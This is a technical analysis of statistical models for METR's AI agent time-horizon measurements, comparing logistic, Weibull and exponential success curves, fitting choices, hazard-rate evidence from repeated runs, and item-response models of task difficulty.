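For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks, with equal weight on each group. The logistic curve fits these rates exactly, with an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. A new version of the agent does equally well on the two shorter groups but succeeds on 30% of the 16-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve is now flatter, with β = 0.69 instead of 1.06. The 50% horizon rises from 120 to about 202 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls to 27 minutes, even though the new version does no worse on any group of tasks.

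Similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons only weakly confirm each other, because the ratio of the two horizons depends only on the slope β. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, which mostly means that the fitted slopes had no strong trend.

METR would prefer a more flexible curve for high success rates, but it wanted a method that people could easily understand, and it has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Reproducing its analysis also already takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for confidence intervals. METR considers 99% horizons beyond what it can measure, because that would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. The 23 seconds in the table is therefore only the result of arithmetic, not a reliable estimate.

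### One slope per agent or one for all

METR adapted its curve from item response theory, a statistical method for analyzing exam results. In the standard two-parameter version, each person has an ability, and each question has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Kwa and colleagues replaced difficulty with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, and gave the slope to the agent instead of the task. This requires fewer parameters because there are far fewer agents than tasks. It also makes each agent's time horizon depend only on its own results, so METR can add a new agent without changing the estimates for older ones.

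The alternative is to keep a separate h for each agent but use one β for all of them. With Nguyen and Fithian's 26 agents, this reduces the number of parameters from 52 to 27.

Separate slopes make sense if agents differ in how quickly their success falls with task length, and there is some sign that they do. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that METR's fitted curves have become flatter over successive releases. But this trend is noisy. It accounts for about 30% of the variation in slope (an R² of 0.3), compared with over 80% for the trend in time horizons. Part of the flattening may also be an artifact, because both problems described below flatten the curves of strong agents.

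Noisy slope estimates can make the ranking of agents depend on the chosen success rate. Suppose one agent has h = 120 minutes and β = 0.8, and another has h = 100 minutes and β = 1.1. The first has the longer horizon at 50% success, but at 80% its horizon is 21 minutes and the second's is 28. This reversal could reflect a real difference in reliability or just noise in the slopes. With a shared slope, the curves never cross, so the agents rank in the same order at every task length and success rate.

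The best argument for using one slope for all agents is that it predicts better. When METR pulled each agent's slope towards the average, predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as the pull got stronger, and at the limit all agents have the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat separate ones on 11 of 12 held-out scores, and they use it as their baseline.

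One drawback of sharing a slope is that each agent's time horizon depends slightly on which other agents are in the data. More importantly, the 80% horizon becomes the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent, so it can't be used to tell whether one agent is unusually reliable. METR's figures imply a shared slope of about 0.84, which makes every 80% horizon a little under a fifth of the 50% horizon. We think a shared slope is the better default for comparing agents' 50% horizons with this amount of data. For judging whether a particular agent is reliable on short tasks, its results on those tasks are better evidence than its 80% horizon.

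### A penalty that flattened the curves

Until March 3, 2026, METR's code didn't maximize the weighted log-likelihood. It maximized

C · (weighted log-likelihood) − β²,

with C set to 10. Analysts often add a penalty like this to stop parameters from taking extreme values when data are scarce. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that task length made no difference to success. METR had no good reason to pull slopes in that direction, and describes the penalty as a mistake.

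The penalty made all the curves slightly too flat, but its effect on h depended on how strong the agent was. For a strong agent, most of the tasks are shorter than h, so flattening the curve lowers the predicted success rates on them. The penalty doesn't apply to h, so the predicted and observed successes still have to balance. This moves the curve to the right and makes the 50% horizon too long. For a weak agent, most of the tasks are longer than h, so flattening the curve raises the predictions for them, and h has to fall. Agents in the middle of the range are less affected.

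The results matched this pattern. When METR corrected the mistake, the 50% horizons of recent agents fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier agents changed less. The penalty had also generally lowered agents' 80% horizons, because a flatter curve puts them further below h. The corrected code still contains the penalty, but sets C = 100,000, which makes it negligible.

Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in their original analysis and found that it hardly affected the trend in time horizons. This was a reasonable check in early 2025, when the best agents had horizons of under two hours and METR had many longer tasks. By 2026, the leading agents' horizons were close to the top of the range of task lengths, where few results constrain h and the assumed shape of the curve matters much more.

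### Failures on very easy tasks

Correcting the penalty did not fix a larger problem, which is that agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds or minutes. These failures can have a big effect on the estimated task length at which agents succeed half the time.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured 50% horizon in March 2026, at 12 hours. METR changed only the results for tasks under 15 minutes, making every run a success, and then refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours.

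These horizons imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The steeper curve predicts about one failure in 330 runs of a one-minute task and about one in 1,700 runs of a ten-second task, while the flatter curve predicts about one in 50 and one in 150. If the agent occasionally fails such tasks, the steeper curve assigns those failures a tiny probability, which sharply lowers the likelihood that the fit maximizes.

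Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs at some easy tasks where a curve predicts 99.9%. The average loss in log-likelihood, compared with predicting 90%, is 0.37 per run. If the curve instead predicts 50% for tasks where the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the loss is only 0.02. Both predictions are wrong by about ten percentage points, but the loss on the easy tasks is 18 times as large. Maximizing likelihood therefore flattens the curve, which avoids a few large losses on short tasks but leaves many moderate errors on longer ones.

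The fit has to balance predicted successes against observed ones, so when a flatter curve predicts fewer successes on short and medium tasks, h has to rise to compensate. Little in the data limits this rise, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. In the two fits for Opus 4.6, the predicted success rate on a 24-hour task is about 40% with the real data and 29% with the improved data, although the results on long tasks are the same in both. METR found a substantial drop in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

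This is a bad property for a measure of capability. A slip on a ten-second task, such as a formatting error, is very weak evidence of whether an agent can do a day's work, and it shouldn't count in the agent's favor.

### Remedies

One remedy is a ceiling on the predicted success rate. METR multiplied the logistic formula by 0.995, so the predicted chance of failure is at least 1 in 200, however short the task. It based this number loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. If an agent fails easy tasks 3% of the time, though, a ceiling of 99.5% is too high to explain most of those failures. A floor on the predicted success rate can similarly account for lucky guesses. Some of METR's shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions that an agent can guess correctly 25% of the time, but Kwa and colleagues report that this matters only for GPT-2 and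 GPT-3.

Another option is a curve with thicker tails, which approaches 100% more slowly. METR tried one based on the Cauchy distribution:

p = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(β(ln h − ln t)).

For the same h and β, this curve has almost the same 80% horizon as the logistic. With h = 120 minutes and β = 0.8, however, it predicts failure on 8% of one-minute tasks, compared with 2% for the logistic, so an occasional failure there is no great surprise. It may go too far, since it also predicts failure on 6% of ten-second tasks. The tail is equally thick at the other end, which makes the curve more optimistic about very long tasks. (METR also tried a Weibull curve, which differs from the logistic mainly on long tasks.)

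The analyst can also keep the logistic curve but fit it by minimizing the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. A ten-point error then adds about 0.01 to the total being minimized, wherever it occurs. In the example above, the error on easy tasks would count about as much as the error on medium ones, instead of 18 times as much. But the squared error is almost the same whether the predicted failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, so this method is a poor choice for someone who cares about very high reliability.

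Fitting the same slope for every agent also helps, because one agent's failures on easy tasks then can't flatten its curve without flattening all the others equally. The table compares some of METR's fits for Opus 4.6. Its values are approximate because METR gives several of the underlying numbers only as percentage changes.

| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Own slope | 12 hours | 1.2 hours |
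| Own slope, all tasks under 15 minutes marked as solved | 9 hours | just over 2 hours |
| Own slope, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |

The ceiling makes little difference, probably because the agent fails easy tasks more often than once in 200 runs. The shared slope brings the 50% horizon close to the value METR got by removing failures on easy tasks. Across the reasonable alternatives METR tried, the 50% horizons of recent agents fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

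These differences are large enough to change the ranking of the leading agents, but they are small compared with the uncertainty from having so few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which contains all four 50% horizons in the table.

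## Choosing a survival curve and knowing what it can show

METR took its logistic curve from the statistics of exams, which doesn't describe how an agent fails partway through a task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, starts by assuming that a mistake could ruin the run at any point in the task. The hazard is the rate of such mistakes per minute of human time, given no failure so far. The success rate on a task that takes people t minutes is the probability of getting through all t minutes without such a mistake.

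### A constant hazard

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this for METR's first release of data. The success rate is then an exponential curve,

p = (1/2)^(t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive element, since every further h of human time halves the success rate. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks.

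Ord starts with a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right. If it gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes a chain of 69 about half the time. The subtasks can be unequal, as long as the chance of getting through any stretch of work depends only on how long that stretch takes a person. One 60-minute task is then as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. It would also mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

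Under a constant hazard, the horizon for success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln(1/2). The 80% horizon is then 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The best agent in the original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. But the ratios Kwa and colleagues found range from a sixth to a quarter, all below 0.32.

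Ord compared the curves by eye and judged that the exponential fitted about as well as the logistic overall, with one parameter instead of two. He therefore offered it as a default that others should try to overturn with a formal test. The people who supplied METR's human times already looked like an exception. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but they were still above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which halves the success rate once per doubling of length instead of once per half-life and so understates the gap.)

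### A hazard that changes

The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, κ:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^κ).

With κ = 1, this is the exponential. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Each doubling of the distance covered multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ − 1).

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted this curve to METR's data. The estimated κ was below 1 for every agent, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading agents, and about 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, a κ of 0.6 means that the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the distance covered doubles, and a κ of 0.37 means that it falls by about a third. Hamilton interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas agents keep making random errors throughout. Stronger agents had lower hazards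 overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton also warned that the curve's two parameters are correlated and were estimated from limited data, and that longer tasks in the data tend to be harder.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because κ was significantly below 1 for every agent. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He concluded that agents do better than a constant hazard predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him. It had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, and under the Weibull curve the ratio of the two depends only on κ, so he had expected a low, human-like κ. The estimate was instead much like those for the other agents, and he suspects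 noise explains the discrepancy.

How the hazard changes during a task also affects how much error rates must fall for time horizons to grow. Dividing the hazard by some factor at every point in the task multiplies every horizon by that factor only if the hazard is constant, although Ord claims in the web version of his 2025 essay that this holds whatever the shape of the curve. Under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, halving the hazard everywhere multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, and cutting it by about a third is enough to double them. A seven-month doubling of time horizons would then require a slower fall in error rates than under a constant hazard.

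### One prediction under three curves

Take the agent from the previous section, with a 50% horizon of two hours and a logistic slope of 0.8, which give it an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.654 has the same two horizons. An exponential curve can match only one of them, so let it have the same 50% horizon. For a 16-hour task, t/h is 8, and the three predictions are

- exponential: 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004
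- Weibull: 8^0.654 ≈ 3.9, and 0.5^3.9 ≈ 0.07
- logistic: 8^0.8 ≈ 5.3, and 1/(1 + 5.3) ≈ 0.16.

| Human time | Exponential | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| 15 minutes | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 18% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 7% | 16% |

The exponential differs clearly from the other two curves for both the shortest and the longest tasks. The Weibull and the logistic are nearly the same up to two hours, but at 16 hours the logistic gives more than twice the Weibull's success rate. Even that difference would be hard to detect with METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all of them took 16 hours and this agent tried each once, it would solve about two under the Weibull and about five under the logistic, and luck and the choice of tasks could easily hide that difference.

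Neither curve clearly fits the data better. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven agents and the logistic for seven others, with the logistic slightly ahead in a joint analysis. METR tested both on task families left out of the fit, and they did about equally well. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent most sensitive to the choice, METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 11 hours under the Weibull and 12 under the logistic.

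The choice of curve matters much more at very high reliability. The example agent's 99% horizon is 104 seconds under the exponential, 23 seconds under the logistic and 11 seconds under the Weibull. The logistic and Weibull differ only twofold because they were set to agree at 80% in this example. With a logistic slope of 1 and a Weibull κ of 0.6, both within the range of published fits, the gap is 12-fold for the same 50% horizon. Ord cites a 20-fold gap. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

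An analyst who needs success rates between about 50% and 90% can use either two-parameter curve. For tasks several times longer than the 50% horizon, it is more honest to report the range between the two curves' predictions.

### The logistic curve as a contest

The logistic, like the Weibull, can come from a simple account of how agents fail. This weakens one argument for the Weibull, which is that it describes a process of failure while the logistic only describes a shape. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* starts from the observation that a longer task has more subtasks and is also more likely to include a very hard one. Bradley–Terry scores rate players so that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their scores.

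Suppose each subtask has a random difficulty, and a task is as hard as its hardest subtask. A task with n subtasks draws n random numbers. The agent draws m numbers from the same distribution, where m measures its ability, and it succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the largest of all, so

p = m / (m + n) = 1 / (1 + n/m).

If the number of subtasks is proportional to human time, this is exactly the logistic curve with slope 1, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which n equals m. With one subtask per minute, an agent with m = 120 completes an eight-hour task with probability 120/600 = 0.2.

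The contest fixes the slope, so it has only one free parameter, unlike METR's curve. The prediction does fairly well. Using METR's code, Hilton got slopes from 0.71 to 1.13 for 14 agents. Most were a little below 1, as one would expect if human times are noisy measures of the number of subtasks. The slope for people was 0.56, which is harder to explain this way.

Neither explanation is complete, because a constant hazard doesn't allow for recovery from small errors, and the contest assumes that an agent can fail only at the hardest subtask. In a reply to Hilton, Ord suggested that a more natural model would have the agent face the subtasks one by one, with a different chance of success at each. Hilton agrees that in the ideal model longer tasks would have both more subtasks and harder ones, but thinks the data are too noisy to fit it.

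### Mixtures that look like a falling hazard

The contest shows that a survival curve can suggest a falling hazard even when the hazard is constant within each run. Once the agent has drawn its numbers, each subtask has the same chance of exceeding the agent's best number, so the hazard doesn't change during the run. But the best number is higher on some runs than on others, and the runs that get far are mostly the ones where it was high. The failure rate averaged over runs therefore falls with length.

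Differences between tasks have the same effect. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, with a constant hazard on each kind. Its average success rate is 73% on half-hour tasks, 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. Someone who read these averages as the survival curve of a single process would conclude that 27% of runs fail in the first half hour, 20% of the survivors fail in the second, and only 4% of those remaining fail in the half hour before the eight-hour mark. The apparent hazard falls more than sixfold, even though the actual hazard stays constant throughout each task.

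Ord had raised this possibility in 2025, for tasks in a footnote and for people of different ability in the main text. Zhao shows that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less is exactly the average of exponential curves with different half-lives. For example, if hazards λ vary across tasks with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/h, the average of e^(−λt) is 1/(1 + t/h), which is the logistic curve with a slope of 1.

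For slopes β below 1, the proof uses Bernstein's theorem. A curve that starts at 1 is an average of falling exponentials exactly when its successive derivatives alternate in sign, so that the curve falls, the fall slows down, the slowing itself slows down, and so on. The function 1/(1 + u) has this property. Replacing u with (t/h)^β preserves it when β is at most 1, because the derivatives of (t/h)^β then also alternate in sign, starting with a positive one. When β is above 1, the logistic curve is not an average of falling exponentials, because its hazard rises at first. The hazard of a mixture of constant hazards can never rise, since the tasks with high hazards drop out first.

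Most of METR's fitted slopes are below 1, so most of its curves are compatible with a constant hazard on every task. A quick check for this compatibility is whether a curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

Constant hazards are only one possibility. Zhao also considers a frailty model, in which an unobserved multiplier Z makes the hazard of one task higher or lower than that of another. The success rate on a task of length t is

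p = exp(−Z · (t/s)ᵏ),

where s is a scale shared by all tasks and k is the shape within each task. The average curve has its own shape, and mixing can only make it flatter than the curves inside it. A Weibull average with shape κ can come from any k that is at least κ, and a logistic average with slope β from any k that is at least β. No amount of data on single runs would narrow this down. Hamilton's κ of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated a constant hazard with widely varying frailty, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53.

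The comparison between agents and people is just as uncertain. The κ of 0.37 for people could arise because they recover from mistakes better than agents do, or because the human data combine people of different skill levels and tasks that suited some of them better than others.

### What a second run reveals

Repeated runs provide the missing information because two runs of the same task share its frailty, Z. If one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z · H), where H is (t/s)ᵏ, then both succeed with probability exp(−Z · 2H). This is also the probability of one success on a task with the same frailty and twice the H, which is a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The pass^2 curve is therefore the ordinary success curve shifted towards shorter tasks by a factor of 2^(1/k), and k can be calculated from the size of the shift.

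The next table applies this to two-hour tasks, for the agent with a two-hour horizon and a logistic slope of 0.8. All three rows have the same success curve.

| Shape within a task | Shift | Both of two runs succeed | Second run succeeds after a first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8, falling hazard | 2.4 | 33% | 33% |
| k = 1, constant hazard | 2 | 36% | 27% |
| k = 2, rising hazard | 1.4 | 43% | 14% |

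Runs of the same task agree more closely when k is higher. If success falls steeply with length within each task but gently on average across tasks, tasks of the same length must differ a lot, and an agent that fails one of them once will probably fail it again. How closely runs agree determines whether a failed run is worth repeating.

The argument doesn't depend on the Weibull form. Zhao shows that if the average hazard up to each point in a task never rises, the shift must be at least a factor of two everywhere, so a smaller shift is evidence against a falling or constant hazard. These conclusions require that runs of the same task are independent and that the spread of frailty is the same for short and long tasks. Zhao's estimator also assumes that the average curve is logistic.

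In the frailty model's row with k = 1, the correlation between two runs rises from 0.34 for 15-minute tasks to 0.46 for two-hour tasks and 0.54 for 16-hour ones, whereas a beta-binomial model with a single rho has the same correlation at every length. Nguyen and Fithian's estimate of rho can't show which model better describes the agreement between runs, because it leaves out differences in difficulty.

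### Whether long tasks start like short ones

Using k to describe what happens during a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard for the agent as a one-hour task. METR's data can't show whether this is true, because each task has only one length and METR recorded only whether the agent completed the whole task.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 10-step tasks and 50% of 20-step tasks. These results fit either a rising or a falling hazard. If the agent gets the first ten steps of the longer tasks right 80% of the time, it fails 20% of runs in the first half and 37.5% of the remaining runs in the second, so the hazard rises. If the longer tasks are harder from the start and the agent gets their first ten steps right only 65% of the time, it fails 35% of runs in the first half and 23% of the remaining runs in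 the second, so the hazard falls.

Zhao proves that this is a general problem. Whenever success on each task would fall as the task got longer, a single survival curve can pass through the final success rates. A model that assumes every short task is the beginning of a longer one (the prefix assumption) will then fit perfectly, so no statistical method that uses only final results can detect that the model is wrong. The results can contradict the assumption only in special cases, such as when longer tasks have higher success rates.

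To test the assumption directly, Zhao used an arithmetic task whose steps a program can check. The AI system starts with a given number and, at each step, multiplies the previous result by the next number on one list and adds the next number on another. Each 24-step task is identical to the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight AI model, attempted 100 instances eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48. The difference is 15.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.7 to 20.1. The model did worse on the shared steps in the longer version for 65 instances, better for 17 and the same for 18.

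Zhao repeated the test on two fresh sets of 100 instances and found differences of 9.5 to 14 points. The result also held for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, whose success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in 96-step tasks than in 48-step tasks. Some of its 96-step runs gave no readable answer, but the difference is still at least 22.8 points if all of those count as correct.

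Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. Giving it the 48-step lists but asking for only 24 steps was almost as harmful as asking for all 48. The longer lists added only 144 tokens, and researchers usually look for problems with long inputs at much greater lengths. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half the effect, and asking for more steps also seemed to do harm.

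The same experiments also give direct evidence about the hazard within a run, and this evidence doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. If the average hazard never rose, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For Qwen3-8B it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average, so the hazard rose on at least some instances. Zhao's two-run method, applied only to final results, correctly showed a rising hazard but overstated the rise. In one of the repeats it gave k = 5.2, compared with 3.6 from checkpoints within the 48-step runs.

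A rising hazard also fits the step-by-step measurements in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on individual turns falls as a task goes on. Part of the decline occurs even when every earlier turn is correct, which they attribute to the growing length of the input. Planting errors in the earlier turns lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and planting more errors lowered it more. Larger AI systems were no less vulnerable to the effect of earlier errors. This effect is nearly the opposite of an agent becoming less likely to fail once it has survived the early stages.

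Both sets of experiments use artificial tasks, without the chances to run tests and fix mistakes that agents have in software work. They show that the hazard can rise and that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how often either happens in tasks like METR's. On Zhao's task, asking for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value, brought the error rate back down to that of a short task. Doing the same with real work would require checking the intermediate result.

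### METR's data reanalysed

Zhao applied the two-run method to both of METR's releases and found no sign of a falling hazard. Zhao tested more than 600 combinations of agent and choice of data, and the 95% interval for k was never entirely below 1. These combinations overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 600 independent tests would.

Among the strongest agents, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval lies entirely above 1 for all five in the first release and nine of the ten in the second. If the prefix assumption holds, an interval above 1 means that the hazard rises. If it doesn't, the interval may mean only that difficulty for agents grows more than in proportion to human time. Zhao found that the assumption failed on the arithmetic task, where longer tasks were harder from the start. That kind of failure makes k look too high.

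Runs launched together can also push the estimate of k up, because a shared fault, such as a broken server, makes their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. All five agents in the first release still had intervals above 1. In the second release, only five agents had enough such pairs, and three of them had intervals above 1. The estimate for GPT-5 was 3.3 in the first release, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.1, and 2.2 in the second, with an interval from 1.2 to 4.4. A direct check found no extra agreement within batches, but the check was weak. In simulations, it detected an extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

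The result depends most on the human times. When Zhao used only tasks with measured times, three of the five agents in the first release still had intervals above 1, but none of the ten in the second did. This may be partly because very few of the measured tasks are long, which makes the intervals wider, but the estimates themselves also moved. Across all the agents with enough data in the second release, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with experts' estimates only. Each kind of task alone gives a value closer to a constant hazard than both kinds together. This could happen if the two kinds differ in difficulty and their proportions change with length, or if there are errors in the times. Zhao couldn't identify the cause.

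According to Zhao, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), an anonymous paper under review, also puts k above 1 after correcting for differences between tasks. It applies a different statistical method to the same METR data, and it also depends on the assumption that difficulty doesn't change with length. Together, the two analyses undermine the claim that an agent's risk of failing falls as a task goes on. The evidence that the risk rises is much weaker, and in the newer release it disappears if one relies only on the measured times.

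A benchmark that already repeats its runs could collect better data with little extra work. It would have to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and include tasks of different lengths that begin in the same way. Running each task at both lengths gives the most exact test, but it isn't essential. When Zhao discarded half the data, keeping only one length for each of the 100 instances, the test still detected the effect in all 200 random splits for one experiment and in 76% of them for another.

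## Allowing for tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

If most agents fail a ten-minute task that people find routine, the next agent will probably struggle with it too. A curve based only on human time doesn't account for this. Item response theory, the exam-analysis method from which METR adapted its curve, does so by estimating a latent difficulty for each task from the agents' results.

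### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

A student's percentage of correct answers depends partly on which questions happened to be in the exam. Item response theory corrects for this. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, has only an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question:

logit p = ability − difficulty.

For agents, p is the success rate on a task. We have to estimate abilities and difficulties together, because each is needed to interpret the other. Suppose agent X succeeds on 80% of runs at task 1 and 50% at task 2, while agent Y has tried only task 1, with 50% success. If we set the difficulty of task 1 to 0, Y's ability is 0 and X's is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. X succeeds half the time on task 2, so the difficulty of task 2 is also 1.39. The model then predicts that Y would succeed on 20% of runs at task 2.

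The model's predictions depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 5 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. The numbers therefore have no meaning until something outside the model, such as the time humans take to do the tasks, gives them a scale.

The two-parameter version multiplies the difference between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty by the task's slope, called its discrimination. If the discrimination is near zero, every agent succeeds about half the time, so we learn little about any agent from its result on that task.

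Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fitted the two-parameter version to METR's first release and four other benchmarks, without using any human times. They had results for only 51% of the pairs of agents and tasks, but discarding half of those results hardly changed the ranking of tasks by difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.97), so they had enough data. However, the difficulty of a task that no agent has solved is poorly determined, because the task could be slightly too hard or impossible. Liu, Gala and colleagues left such tasks out of their analysis of a set of cybersecurity challenges.

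### Human time as a predictor of difficulty

When Liu and colleagues compared their difficulties with METR's human times, the logarithm of human time rose roughly in a straight line with difficulty. The line accounted for 81% of the variation in log human time, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They then used the line to predict human times for the cybersecurity challenges, and 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the time taken by the first human team or person to solve the challenge.

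Human time can also go into the model from the start:

difficulty = a + b · ln t + remainder,

where t is the task's human time, and a and b are the same for all tasks. The remainder is a random number for each task, with a mean of zero, that makes the task harder or easier for agents than others of its length. METR's curve is the special case in which every remainder is zero. With this equation, an analyst can predict success on a new task from its length alone, and then improve the prediction as results for that task come in.

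Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model of this kind to METR's second release and found that tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. So a ten-minute task is as hard as an average 47-minute task if it is one standard deviation harder than average, and as hard as an average 3.7-hour task if it is two standard deviations harder.

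### Nguyen and Fithian's two models

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with log human time. Their Model 1 is

logit p = α − β · f(log₂ t),

where α is the agent's ability, β is a slope shared by all agents, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve can bend but never fall. It is a spline, made of cubic pieces that join smoothly, with four joints inside the range of task lengths. Stretching f and shrinking β by the same factor would give identical predictions, so they fix f to equal log₂ t at the shortest and longest human times. If f equals log₂ t everywhere, Model 1 is the logistic curve with a shared slope.

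All 26 agents share the same f. METR had already tried fitting a separate spline for each agent, and these did no better than the logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the agents didn't share a curve. One agent's results are too few to show where difficulty levels off, but the results of all 26 together may be enough.

Model 1 still treats tasks of the same length as equally hard. Model 2 describes how an outcome arises in four steps:

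1. The task gets a difficulty, d = f(log₂ t) + u + v. The family effect u is the same for every task in a family, and the task effect v is the task's own. Both come from normal distributions with mean zero, and their spreads can change with human time.
2. The agent's predicted success rate on the task is m, where logit m = α − β · d.
3. The agent's actual success rate on the task, p, comes from a beta distribution with mean m and dispersion rho.
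4. Each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others.

For example, suppose β is 1 and an agent has a logit of 1, or a 73% chance of success, on a one-hour task of average difficulty. A second one-hour task comes from a family that is harder than average by 1, but the task is easier than the rest of its family by 0.5. The agent's logit on the second task is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so m is 0.62. If rho is 0.3, the agent's actual success rate on this task varies around 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.27.

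The third step is needed because a single ability value for the agent and a single difficulty value for the task don't fully describe how the agent will do. An agent may know the software library that a task requires, while a stronger agent doesn't. The first agent's runs at that task will then agree with each other more often than we would expect from its ability and the task's difficulty.

The family effect replaces METR's square-root weights. If agents do unexpectedly badly on one task in a family, Model 2 raises its difficulty estimates for the others by an amount that depends on how similar tasks in the same family are in the data.

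Fitting Model 2 means finding the parameters that make the observed results most likely, without knowing the difficulties. Nguyen and Fithian use an algorithm that alternates between estimating the difficulties from the current f and other parameters, and re-estimating f and those parameters from the difficulties. Each estimated difficulty combines the results of every agent that tried the task with what f predicts for its length, so the estimate for a task with few results stays close to that prediction.

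Model 2 has no single success rate for tasks of length t, since they differ in difficulty. To get an agent's success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average over all the difficulties that a new task from a new family could have:

p(t) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β · d))).

Here d is normally distributed with mean f(log₂ t) and variance equal to the sum of the variances of u and v. This average doesn't depend directly on rho, because the beta distribution in the third step has mean m, so rho affects the curve only through the fit.

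### Little change in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes

In the fitted models, difficulty rises almost linearly with log human time over most of the range, but it barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task in METR's collection is, on average, only slightly harder for agents than a 3-minute one. Both models predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than the shared-slope logistic did, and most of the improvement came from agents with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

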